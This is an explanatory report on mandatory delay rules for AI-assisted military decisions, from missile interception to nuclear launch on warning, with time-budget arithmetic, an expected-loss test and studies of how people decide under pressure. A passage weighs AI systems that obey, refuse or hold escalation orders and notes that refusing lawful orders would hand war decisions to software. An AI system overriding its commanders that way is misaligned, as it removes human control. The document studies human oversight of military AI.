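# Mandatory deliberation delays and machine-speed military threats

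## What a delay rule is and which decisions it would slow

A delay rule requires that a set time pass, or that a named person or body consent, before a military action goes ahead. Some people propose such rules for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work for a state, so that humans have time to deliberate before a system takes a step that could widen a war. Whether a delay is sensible depends on the step. Suppose a warship's radar picks up a missile a few kilometres out, and the ship's automated defences have seconds to shoot it down. A one-hour wait may well lead to the loss of the ship. Now suppose a government at peace is considering a first strike on a rival, and an AI system has drawn up the plan and is ready to transmit the orders. An hour's wait would do the government almost no harm, since nobody is attacking it and it chose the moment itself. A rule that slowed all "military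 action by AI" would impose the same wait in both cases.

### Obey, refuse or hold

The idea of a delay rule comes from a narrower question about what a state's AI system should do when someone asks it to escalate a conflict. Escalating means taking an action likely to widen the conflict or make it more violent, such as a cyberattack that shuts down another country's power grid. The system could obey the order, refuse it, or hold it and ask humans to decide.

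An AI system that always obeys leaves responsibility with the commanders, but it will carry out a mistaken order as fast as a sound one. Current US procurement policy leans toward obedience. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to use models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military applications and to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. That contract term is at the root of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

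Some legal scholars defend refusal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues argue from the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot profit from harm done through someone else. Such AI agents would refuse an order to massacre prisoners. The proposal would do much less to prevent escalation, because a lawful order can still start a larger war, and a system that refused lawful orders would hand a decision about war to software and to whoever trained it.

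A hold leaves the decision with people. Research on "intelligent disobedience", a term from guide dog training, offers one model of how a system might decide to hold. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), the system keeps standing goals such as the handler's safety, infers the plan behind an instruction and checks that plan against the goals. If they conflict, it works out what to do in a "mediation" step before acting. With a hold, humans do the mediation instead. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes an architecture of this sort, in which ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher levels of review and a model's output can never trigger force directly.

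The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, is a limited official precedent for a delay rule. It requires a weapon to break off an attack or get more input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A delay rule would instead depend on how grave the action is, so it would apply even when the machine is doing exactly what the commander wanted.

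A delay rule sets how long an action is held, since a hold with no end amounts to a refusal. The rule also needs a default, which determines whether the action proceeds, is dropped, or stays on hold if nobody has answered when the time runs out.

### Three forms of delay

The delay can be a fixed waiting time, a hold until a second person consents, or a vote by a legislature.

Under a fixed wait, an order to strike might take effect six hours after the head of government gives it. The rule guarantees this time but doesn't require anyone to spend it thinking about the decision.

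A consent rule requires a second official to agree but sets no minimum time for the decision. That official might agree in two seconds or be unreachable for a day. Nuclear-armed states differ on whether the leader needs anyone else's consent. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), say that in France, Russia and the United States the leader alone decides on a nuclear strike, while China may require authorisation from a collective body. They also suggest that several layers of human authorisation could reduce the risk from technical failures and from the biases that AI advice can introduce.

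Requiring a legislative vote involves many people in the decision, usually adds a good deal of time, and gives the decision a public legitimacy that a waiting period or a deputy's signature does not. However, a vote gives up secrecy and may be impossible when members cannot meet. The best-known example is the proposal to require approval from the US Congress for any nuclear first use.

The form of rule that helps depends on the error it is meant to prevent. The SIPRI paper follows a common division of escalation into deliberate (the state means to escalate), inadvertent (it crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to) and accidental (someone acts by mistake or without authority). A plain wait helps most against accidents. If better sensor data will expose a false alarm in ten minutes, a ten-minute wait is enough. Preventing inadvertent escalation takes someone who understands how the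 rival will interpret the strike, which is a reason to require a second signature from outside the military chain. A mandatory delay probably does little to stop a leader who is set on escalating, because the leader can wait it out. Only a person or body with the power to block the decision makes a difference in that case.

### What the human approves

Two phrases describe how much control a person has over a weapon system. "Human in the loop" means that the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can recognise and track a target by itself, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when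 a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles under an officer's supervision. Anduril has also marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", so the label can depend more on how a military chooses to use a machine than on what the machine can do.

Requiring a human in the loop adds very little delay, since one operator can approve in a second without anyone else's review. US policy does not require even this, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that officials and commentators keep citing such a requirement. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that a Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that "a human operator has always been in the loop" under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not define that phrase.

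However, the directive treats the ship differently from other cases. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from that review if they target objects and not people. For weapons that need the review, deliberation happens long before any battle and concerns the weapon as a whole rather than individual shots. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

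Interception means destroying a weapon in flight toward its target, as when a Patriot battery shoots down a ballistic missile. Firing at the base the missile came from is a separate act, and it may escalate the conflict even when the interception did not.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. US officials usually call this launch under attack. For example, the US president might fire American land-based missiles after satellites showed missiles rising from Russia but before they arrived. The United States and Russia both keep forces ready to do this. First use means using a nuclear weapon before the enemy has used one, as when a state losing a conventional war fires one to halt an invasion.

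### How AI enters the decision without giving the order

Military AI is mostly used before an order is given. Chernavskikh and Palayer sort decision-support software by whether it describes a situation, predicts what will happen, or recommends a response. There are current examples of all three types.

Describing a situation often means merging many data feeds into one picture, which is called sensor fusion. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought software to combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence into a running account of space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* sets a limit of five seconds between receiving data and displaying it, with a goal of two. The software would send its output to human operators and, through direct machine connections, to automated command systems.

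The next step is to identify the object. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other methods could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or identify a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack.

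Software can propose what to do. The Department of War announced the Pentagon's Agent Network in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It does not select or strike targets on its own.

Nuclear forces are behind the rest of the military in adopting AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that AI for US nuclear operations is getting lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But leaders facing a nuclear decision rely on the same intelligence as everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into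 its launch procedures, but thought its spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain". Leaders might then not know that AI had shaped the information in front of them, and a ban on AI giving the launch order would not change that. The text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but Liang notes that it leaves out a proposed ban on using AI to target such weapons.

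Faster software can leave people more time to decide or less. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide and to de-escalate. That is right where physics sets the deadline. A missile's flight time is fixed, so every second saved on detection gives the president another second to decide. Elsewhere people set the deadline, and they tend to shorten it when software produces options within seconds. A commander who takes an hour then looks slow, and one who expects the enemy to have similar tools has reason to hurry. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, counts such compressed timelines among the ways AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, because they leave fewer chances to de-escalate.

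A large number of targets also reduces the time available for each decision. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led US Central Command, said the command's AI-supported system could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. A single reviewer working around the clock would have under a minute and a half for each. Adding reviewers allows more time per target, but that time shrinks again if the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers.

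### Two opposed worries

People who favour delay fear that speed turns approval into a formality. Their concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, which gets worse under time pressure. Having a person in the loop does not solve the problem by itself. Messmer recalls that US Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when an AI agent decides which data matter and what they mean, human judgment no longer has much effect in that part of the kill chain, the process that runs from finding a target to striking it. If so, a delay rule may not improve the decision at all when reviewers spend the extra hour rereading the machine's own summary. They would need an independent source to check it against.

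One objection to a delay is that it gives the attacker the advantage. Whoever observes, decides and acts faster can strike again before the other side has responded, and if the delay is public, an enemy knows exactly how long it has. Hegseth's memo is often cited for this view, but its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" are about how fast the department should adopt AI. They don't imply that a commander should fire sooner. A better argument for speed is that a ship under attack will sink if its defences wait.

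Supporters and opponents of delay rules often have different decisions in mind. Hardly anyone wants a committee to approve each interception, and hardly anyone argues for starting a nuclear war within seconds. They disagree most about the decisions in between, when an attack may already be under way but the evidence for it may be wrong.

| Decision | Rough time available | Effect of a one-hour wait |
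|---|---|---|
| Missile and drone defence | Seconds | The weapon arrives first |
| Cyber defence and cyber retaliation | Seconds to hours | Often ruinous for stopping an intrusion, usually bearable for striking back |
| Nuclear retaliation on warning | Minutes | The warheads land first |
| Nuclear first use | Days or more | Little or none |

The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates. Shanahan gives "mere minutes" for launch on warning and days or weeks for some other nuclear decisions. The last row is the least certain, because a government that feared losing its arsenal to conventional strikes would feel far more hurried than the table suggests.

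The decisions in different rows also rely on some of the same equipment. The satellites that warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional ones, and they can trigger missile defences. Delaying the sensors, or the AI that reads them, would therefore delay both interceptors and retaliation. The delay has to apply to the action, so that the same warning can trigger an interceptor immediately while a nuclear launch has to wait. Sethi recommends an air gap, meaning no network connection, between early-warning systems and launch commands. That would be a natural place for the delay.

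## Working out what a delay gains and what it costs

Judging a delay rule means calculating how much time is available, then whether using some of it to deliberate prevents more harm than it causes. The arithmetic is simple, but finding reliable numbers for it is harder.

### The time budget

The time budget for deliberation is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment a response would still work, minus the time people or machines need to assess the sensor data, pass the assessment to whoever decides, and carry out the response. If a rule requires a longer delay than this, the state has in effect decided not to respond.

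Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, do this calculation for US nuclear retaliation. They start with about 30 minutes, of which the launch sequence takes at least five. That leaves at most 25 minutes for detection by satellite and radar, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the decision. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, put the time between confirmed detection and the last useful order at effectively zero in the worst case.

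A warship's time budget depends on geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it is close. From a height h, the line of sight meets the sea at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by setting R at 8,500 km instead of the true 6,400 km. With h in metres, the distance in kilometres is then 4.12 × √h. The missile has some height of its own, so it comes into view a little earlier, and the two distances add up:

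radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts the altitude of sea-skimming missiles at 2 to 5 metres. With an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, the radar horizon is 18.4 km + 8.2 km, or about 27 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 90 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, roughly Mach 3, it takes 27 seconds. QinetiQ, which sells practice targets to navies, likewise states on its *Aerial targets* page that crews have less than a minute against supersonic sea-skimmers.

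A five-second hold would use 6% of the 90 seconds and 19% of the 27. However, the crew cannot deliberate for all of that time. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, defines reaction time as the time from detecting a threat to launching a missile at it, and warns that debris can hit the ship if the interception is too close. The table below assumes a minimum interception distance of 2 km, an average interceptor speed of 900 metres per second and a reaction time of eight seconds. The reaction time comes from a hypothetical air defence system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998).

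| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to 2 km from the ship | 83 s | 25 s |
| Less reaction time | 8 s | 8 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time left for deliberation | 73 s | 15 s |
| Share that a five-second hold uses | 7% | 34% |

Even a delay within those 15 seconds can limit how a ship uses its interceptors. Navies prefer to fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire again if it missed, which is called shoot-look-shoot. As time runs short, according to the National Research Council, the ship has to fire two interceptors without looking in between, then has time for only one, and finally for none. On the assumptions above, and allowing three seconds for the look, a ship facing the faster missile loses the chance to look and fire again if it holds fire for more than about four seconds. A five-second hold therefore forces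 it to fire two interceptors at once or rely on a single shot. Against the slower missile, it could wait over a minute before losing that chance.

These figures are the best case for the ship because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. A missile that reflects little radar energy may get much closer before the radar detects it, and near a coast the radar also has to distinguish the missile from echoes off the land.

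Sometimes there is too little time for any referral. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) gives a civilian example, in which a fast AI model controlling a mobile network could refer decisions to a slower one. The slower model could write only 41 tokens (word fragments) within the one-second limit, but its shortest answer took 47, so the fast model could only act or abstain. A ship would be in the same position if a rule required a second officer's consent and the officer needed 20 seconds when only 15 were available.

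### Comparing the expected losses

If there is time to wait, the next step is to compare the harm a delay prevents with the harm it causes. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) describes the two errors a president can make after receiving a warning: retaliating when there is no attack, and failing to retaliate when there is one. With the same evidence, making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

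Whether to act depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each error would do. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives a worked example in which the event has a 30% chance of happening, acting on a false alarm brings a loss of 20, and failing to act on a real one brings a loss of 80. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 from acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 from holding back, so acting is better even though the alarm is probably false.

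A delay adds the possibility of learning something before acting, which takes four quantities to describe:

- p is the chance that the warning is real.
- r is the share of false warnings that the wait would expose in time to stop the action.
- F is the loss from acting on a false warning.
- W is the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real.

If the state acts at once, it loses F whenever the warning is false, so its expected loss from error is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, it still acts on the false warnings that the wait fails to expose, which costs (1 − p) × (1 − r) × F, and it pays W whenever the attack is real, which adds p × W. Subtracting one total from the other leaves a short test. Waiting is better when

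(1 − p) × r × F > p × W

The left side is the harm the wait prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. W includes only the harm the wait adds. If incoming warheads will destroy a city whether or not the president retaliates, the loss of the city does not count toward W. But if the extra time might lead reviewers to dismiss a real warning, W includes the expected harm from that mistake.

Only the ratio of F to W matters, so any unit works as long as both use it. This helps when analyzing nuclear war, since it is easier to judge whether one outcome is ten times worse than another than to put a price on either.

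### Three worked cases

All the numbers in this table are invented to show how the test works. The units differ from row to row.

| Case | p | r | F | W | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, five-second wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 50 | Fire now |
| Infected server, ten-minute wait | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 4.0 | Wait, barely |
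| Nuclear launch on warning, ten-minute wait | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 | 450 | 5 | Wait |

In the interceptor case, one unit is the price of an interceptor. A false warning wastes one interceptor and does no other harm. The ship and its crew count for 1,000 units, and the hold raises the chance of losing them by ten percentage points, so W is 100. The hold causes 500 times as much harm as it prevents.

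That result depends on the sky being otherwise empty. Suppose the ship is under a civilian air route, where a false track is usually an airliner, and F rises to 2,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait now prevents 200 units of harm and causes 50, so the crew should hold fire. Exempting all missile defence from the delay, regardless of what else the interceptor might hit, would therefore be too broad.

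In the server case, a monitoring system reports that a server may be infected and proposes to disconnect it. If the warning is false, disconnecting the server interrupts its work for a while, a loss of 10. If the warning is real, the infection spreads during the wait and adds 2 to the loss every minute. The ten-minute wait has a net gain of 0.8, but a shorter wait does better. If an analyst could expose 40% of false warnings in five minutes, a wait of that length would prevent a loss of 3.2 on average and add 2.0, a net gain of 1.2. A 20-minute wait would prevent 6 and add 8, even if the analyst exposed 75% of false warnings. Longer waits do worse because checking catches the obvious errors early, while the infection keeps spreading at the same rate.

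In the nuclear case, F is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake. W is the value of the missiles that enemy warheads would destroy before launch, plus any loss of the ability to give orders. With these numbers, waiting does much more good than harm. Someone who thinks waiting would destroy the country's whole ability to retaliate might set W at 1,000, which would raise the harm to 100, still well below the benefit of 450. To reverse the answer, p would have to be much higher.

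One can find the value of p at which the two sides are equal by rearranging the test:

break-even p = (r × F) / (r × F + W)

With W at 50, the break-even point is 0.91, so a president should wait unless the warning is at least 91% likely to be real. With W at 1,000, the break-even point falls to 0.33. People who disagree about launch on warning may therefore agree about how likely a false alarm is but disagree about how much of the arsenal would survive.

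### What changes the answer

F depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. An administrator can reconnect a healthy server in minutes, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A rule can lower F by allowing the reversible part of an action immediately and delaying the irreversible part. While someone checks the warning, crews can load interceptors, bombers can take off, and a network team can cut one connection. Even these steps may alarm a rival that sees them, and that alarm counts toward F.

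The chance that a warning is real depends on how common attacks are and how good the sensor is. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If an attack comes on one day in 10,000, only about 9% of the sensor's warnings are real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one day in a hundred, about 91% are real. A delay that makes sense in peacetime can therefore be a mistake in a crisis, even with the same sensor. But leaders may overestimate the danger during a crisis, which is also when a false alarm is most likely to lead to war.

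W can grow gradually or jump at a deadline. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, measured both patterns in software that had to act while its surroundings kept changing. In a shooting game, accuracy fell by about six percentage points for each additional 10% of moments that passed without a fresh decision. On a simulated conveyor belt, delay mattered little if a decision arrived within 400 milliseconds, but after that deadline even a perfect decision was useless.

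Military deadlines are often of the conveyor type. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) describes an intelligence analyst who chooses between alerting a leader now and waiting for better evidence. Each possible response needs a minimum lead time, and if the alert leaves less time than that, the full harm of failure follows. The infected server could also have such a deadline. If an intruder is four minutes from reaching the machine that stores everyone's passwords, and losing that machine does 500 units of harm, the ten-minute wait causes 100 units of expected harm to prevent 4.8.

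When a decision has a deadline, the rule should end the wait well before that deadline. Shin and colleagues also found that occasional slow responses from the computer moved the point at which decisions began to miss the deadline. Planners should therefore allow time for slow cases, such as a bad phone line or a sleeping officer, which an average response time would not show.

### When waiting teaches nothing

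A delay prevents harm only if information that can expose a false warning arrives during it. If none arrives, r is close to zero and so is the left side of the test, however terrible a mistaken attack would be. Suppose a satellite reports a missile launch and a radar will be able to confirm it in eight minutes. A five-minute delay would expose very few errors, while a nine-minute delay may expose nearly every error that affects the satellite alone. Extending the delay to 18 minutes might not expose any more.

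The nuclear studies by Marsh and by Barrett and colleagues examine this kind of confirmation. Both compare a policy of launching when one kind of sensor indicates an attack with a policy of requiring two kinds, such as satellites and radar. Waiting for the second leaves leaders less time to decide but removes many false alarms. Marsh found that accidental nuclear war was not very probable when leaders waited for the additional evidence and significantly more likely when they did not. Waiting helped because the second sensor detects missiles in a different way, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

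Reviewers who only reread a machine's summary learn nothing new either, and a second AI model may add little, since two models that read the same satellite feed will share any error in it. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning officer who used to check alarms against raw sensor data, until a new machine-learning system made that data inaccessible. The officer could wait an hour and know no more than at the start. People sometimes notice an error just by thinking again, so r may be above zero, but a rule should not rely on that.

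The absence of a signal can be new information. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's analysis of the weeks before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information that analysts misread at the time. Similarly, if a radar should have detected a missile by now and has not, that is evidence that the satellite that reported it was wrong. This holds only if the radar is working and nobody is jamming it.

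Checking also uses some of the available time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, question the hope that AI will give leaders more time after a nuclear warning. Even a system with an excellent average record can make a rare error, so someone has to verify its report, which could use up all the time the AI saved. Their argument is weaker if the verification can run while the information is on its way to the president.

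A drafter can use these quantities to choose the length of a wait. Both r and W depend on that length, and the best choice maximizes the harm prevented minus the harm caused. Such a wait usually ends just after useful information arrives. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a bridge that may collapse. At each review, the method compares the expected loss from failure with the cost of a warning, and it includes the value of being able to decide later. A military rule could similarly call for a new decision after each sensor report instead of setting one fixed wait.

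### Time pressure from physics and from choice

Physics sets some deadlines, and others result from how a state has built or positioned its forces. Amoroso and colleagues make a related distinction between "inherent" and "induced" scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is the flight time of a nuclear missile, and their example of induced scarcity comes from press investigations of Israel's targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources in those investigations said commanders pressed reviewers to keep up with an AI system's output and judged them by the number of targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. The commanders could have relaxed that pace by asking for fewer targets, since no incoming weapon set it.

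Nuclear deadlines are partly of this second kind. A missile's flight time is a deadline for retaliation only if the weapons or the people who control them would not survive the strike. Falcone and colleagues trace the US option of launching under attack to a 1970s fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. They cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike today. If that is right, W is much smaller than the policy's founders supposed. A state can reduce W further by keeping more weapons on submarines at sea, or by making sure orders can get through after an attack. An order that takes effect later unless the president cancels it would also help, because it would still take effect if the president were killed.

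Physics constrains the ship's deadline, but the navy has some control over it. Raising the radar lets it see farther over the curve of the Earth. A radar on an aircraft at 1,600 metres could in principle see a missile 4 metres above the water from about 173 km, which at 1,000 metres per second gives nearly three minutes instead of 27 seconds. The National Research Council recognises this advantage but points out that a higher radar does not make a small missile any easier to detect. Commanders also choose where to send the ship. Ousborne observes that operating close to a hostile shore reduces warning time, though a navy may have good reasons to be there.

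Some of the pressure to respond quickly comes from a rival's choices. When a rival's submarine moves close to a country's coast, the country has less time to respond, and it cannot regain that time by changing its own rules. It can protect its forces so that it no longer needs to respond quickly, or negotiate to keep the submarine further away.

The distinction matters because a delay rule can look impossible when the obstacle is a state's military posture. If a state says it cannot wait ten minutes before a nuclear launch, one should ask what would have to change so that it could. That change may cost billions of dollars and take a decade. Until the state makes it, the deadline is as real as a physical one, and a drafter has to write the rule for the forces that exist.

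### Where the calculation breaks down

The test is only as good as its estimates, and p is poorly known for rare events. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues had to combine false alarm records from 1977 to 1983 with expert opinion, and they gave many of their inputs as ranges because single values would have been misleading. The break-even point makes this more manageable. If waiting is better for any p below 0.91, two advisers who put p at 0.05 and 0.4 can agree to wait. They need to resolve their disagreement only if the break-even point lies between their estimates.

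F may have no upper limit. Barrett and colleagues cite the possibility that a large nuclear war would reduce food production for years and might even lead to human extinction. If F is infinite, any chance of catching a false alarm justifies any wait, whatever the other numbers are. The loss would also be infinite if a delay weakened deterrence and made a deliberate nuclear attack even slightly more likely. An analysis from the Hudson Institute describes a similar tension in nuclear command between the risks of deliberate use and accidents. When both sides of the test include a catastrophe of the same size, it is more useful to compare the total probability of nuclear war with and without the rule.

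The test also treats p and W as fixed, but an enemy who knows the rule can change both. Ousborne describes how weapon designers study the weaknesses of ship defences and build missiles that exploit them, for example by flying above or below the radar's reach. A known five-second hold would be another weakness. An attacker could raise W by choosing a faster missile, so that the ship loses a shot because of the hold. The attacker could also raise p by attacking more often, because attacks would succeed more often.

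A delay can also make an enemy less dangerous. Falcone and colleagues consider a terrorist group that fakes a missile warning to provoke a nuclear launch. The trick is less likely to work if the president waits for proof, so the group has less reason to try it. They also argue that a rival would gain less from confusing the warning system during a real attack if it expected retaliation anyway, only later. The rival would expect this only if it believed the weapons and the chain of command would survive.

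A drafter should therefore estimate p and W again, assuming the enemy has read the rule and planned around it. Keeping the length of the wait secret would make such planning harder. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some of the uncertainty about when the United States and Russia would launch may be intentional for this reason. But a secret wait cannot reassure a rival who has no way of knowing it exists.

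## Do people and AI models decide better with more time?

When no new sensor report arrives during a delay, the delay improves the decision only if people think better with more time. It also matters whether the AI models that advise them improve with more time.

No experiment appears to have put many people through the same nuclear crisis and given some of them more time than others, which would provide the best evidence. Research on how people respond to nuclear weapons is thin in general. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles published since the end of the Cold War, with only some signs that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies. The evidence on delay therefore has to come from studies that each cover part of the question.

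### The Nuclear Biscuit

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation, comes closest to the situation a president would face. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg designed it. It is named after the "biscuit", the card that US presidents use to identify themselves when ordering a nuclear strike.

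*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a simulation in which the participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure facility, and a digital clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the president has not decided by the time the clock reaches zero. It recommends three attacks, the smallest of which would cause an estimated 5 to 15 million casualties. If the president hesitates, the voice from Strategic Command becomes more insistent.

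According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Many others have tried the simulation in demonstrations, including officials at the 2020 Munich Security Conference. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* mentions members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff among them.

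Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. By one account, about 90% of 79 participants chose a counterstrike. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, says two-thirds did, and adds that people launched even after warnings that the alarm might be false. The two figures may describe different groups, since Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the research as one experiment and two "controlled observations". Accounts also differ on how long participants had to decide. Riles's notes give seven or eight minutes, so the 15 minutes on the clock may include the briefing.

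None of these accounts mentions a version with a longer time limit. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is a deposit of transcripts from the gameplay and the interviews that followed, and it lists no related publication. Without a comparison group that had more time, such as an hour, the study cannot show that more time would have led fewer people to launch. People may have launched because of the short time limit, the warning about losing the missiles, or the list of recommendations, which contained only attacks.

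Weiner's explanation, as Riles summarises it, is that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets before human lives. If so, an extra hour with the same advisers and briefing might change few decisions.

### Adding "do not launch" to the list

Weiner tested the effect of the list of options in a separate survey experiment, which Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in 2025. Some respondents could choose only among nuclear attacks of different sizes. Others also saw an option not to launch, and more of them declined to attack. Those whose choice changed would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest casualties. A president can always refuse to launch, but Weiner suspects that advisers may not mention this option and that a frightened president may not think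 of it.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe the same pattern, in which many people choose "no launch" when they see that option and most choose some form of retaliation when they don't. Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Slovic and his co-authors recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. They also recommend deliberate "friction" to allow time for slow reasoning. The experiment directly supports the first recommendation, but the case for friction rests on more general psychology, such as Slovic and Lin's argument that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions.

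Adding options can also make an attack more likely. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Participants first chose between continuing the war and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike. Some were told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others were told 2 million. The survey then offered both strikes alongside the ground war. Scientific American, describing the results before publication, reported that more people now chose the smaller strike, including many who had first chosen the ground war. The smaller strike looked acceptable next to the larger one, an example of what marketers call the decoy effect, in which a poor option makes another look better.

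These participants were answering an online questionnaire about a war that was already going well for their side. They faced no imminent missile strike, and the researchers asked them to read the scenario carefully, but the way the options were presented still changed their answers. A longer wait would probably not have removed the effect, because participants would have spent it looking at the same misleading comparison. A delay rule could address this by specifying what the decision-maker sees during the wait as well as how long it lasts.

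Psychologists disagree on how far such results apply to real leaders. In Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world*, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf says "compressed time is bad for most decisions and most people" and proposes reducing the time pressure on presidents. Some of the research behind Cerf's project used games in which people traded unfamiliar fruit or bet on the climate. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, does not think such games can support advice on the fate of the world. The survey experiments are closer to the subject, but they tested members of the public who had nothing at stake.

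### How long it takes to see what is happening

A self-driving car may suddenly need its driver to take over, even if the driver has been reading or looking out of the side window. Studies have varied how much time drivers have to take over and measured the result. One proposal for a five-second hold in missile defence relies on these studies.

Lu, Coster and de Winter, in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a map from memory and estimated their speeds. When clips were shorter than about three seconds, people had little awareness of the scene. Their maps improved quickly up to about seven seconds and levelled off somewhere between seven and twelve. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

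In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over and deal with an obstacle ahead. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner, but their reactions were generally worse.

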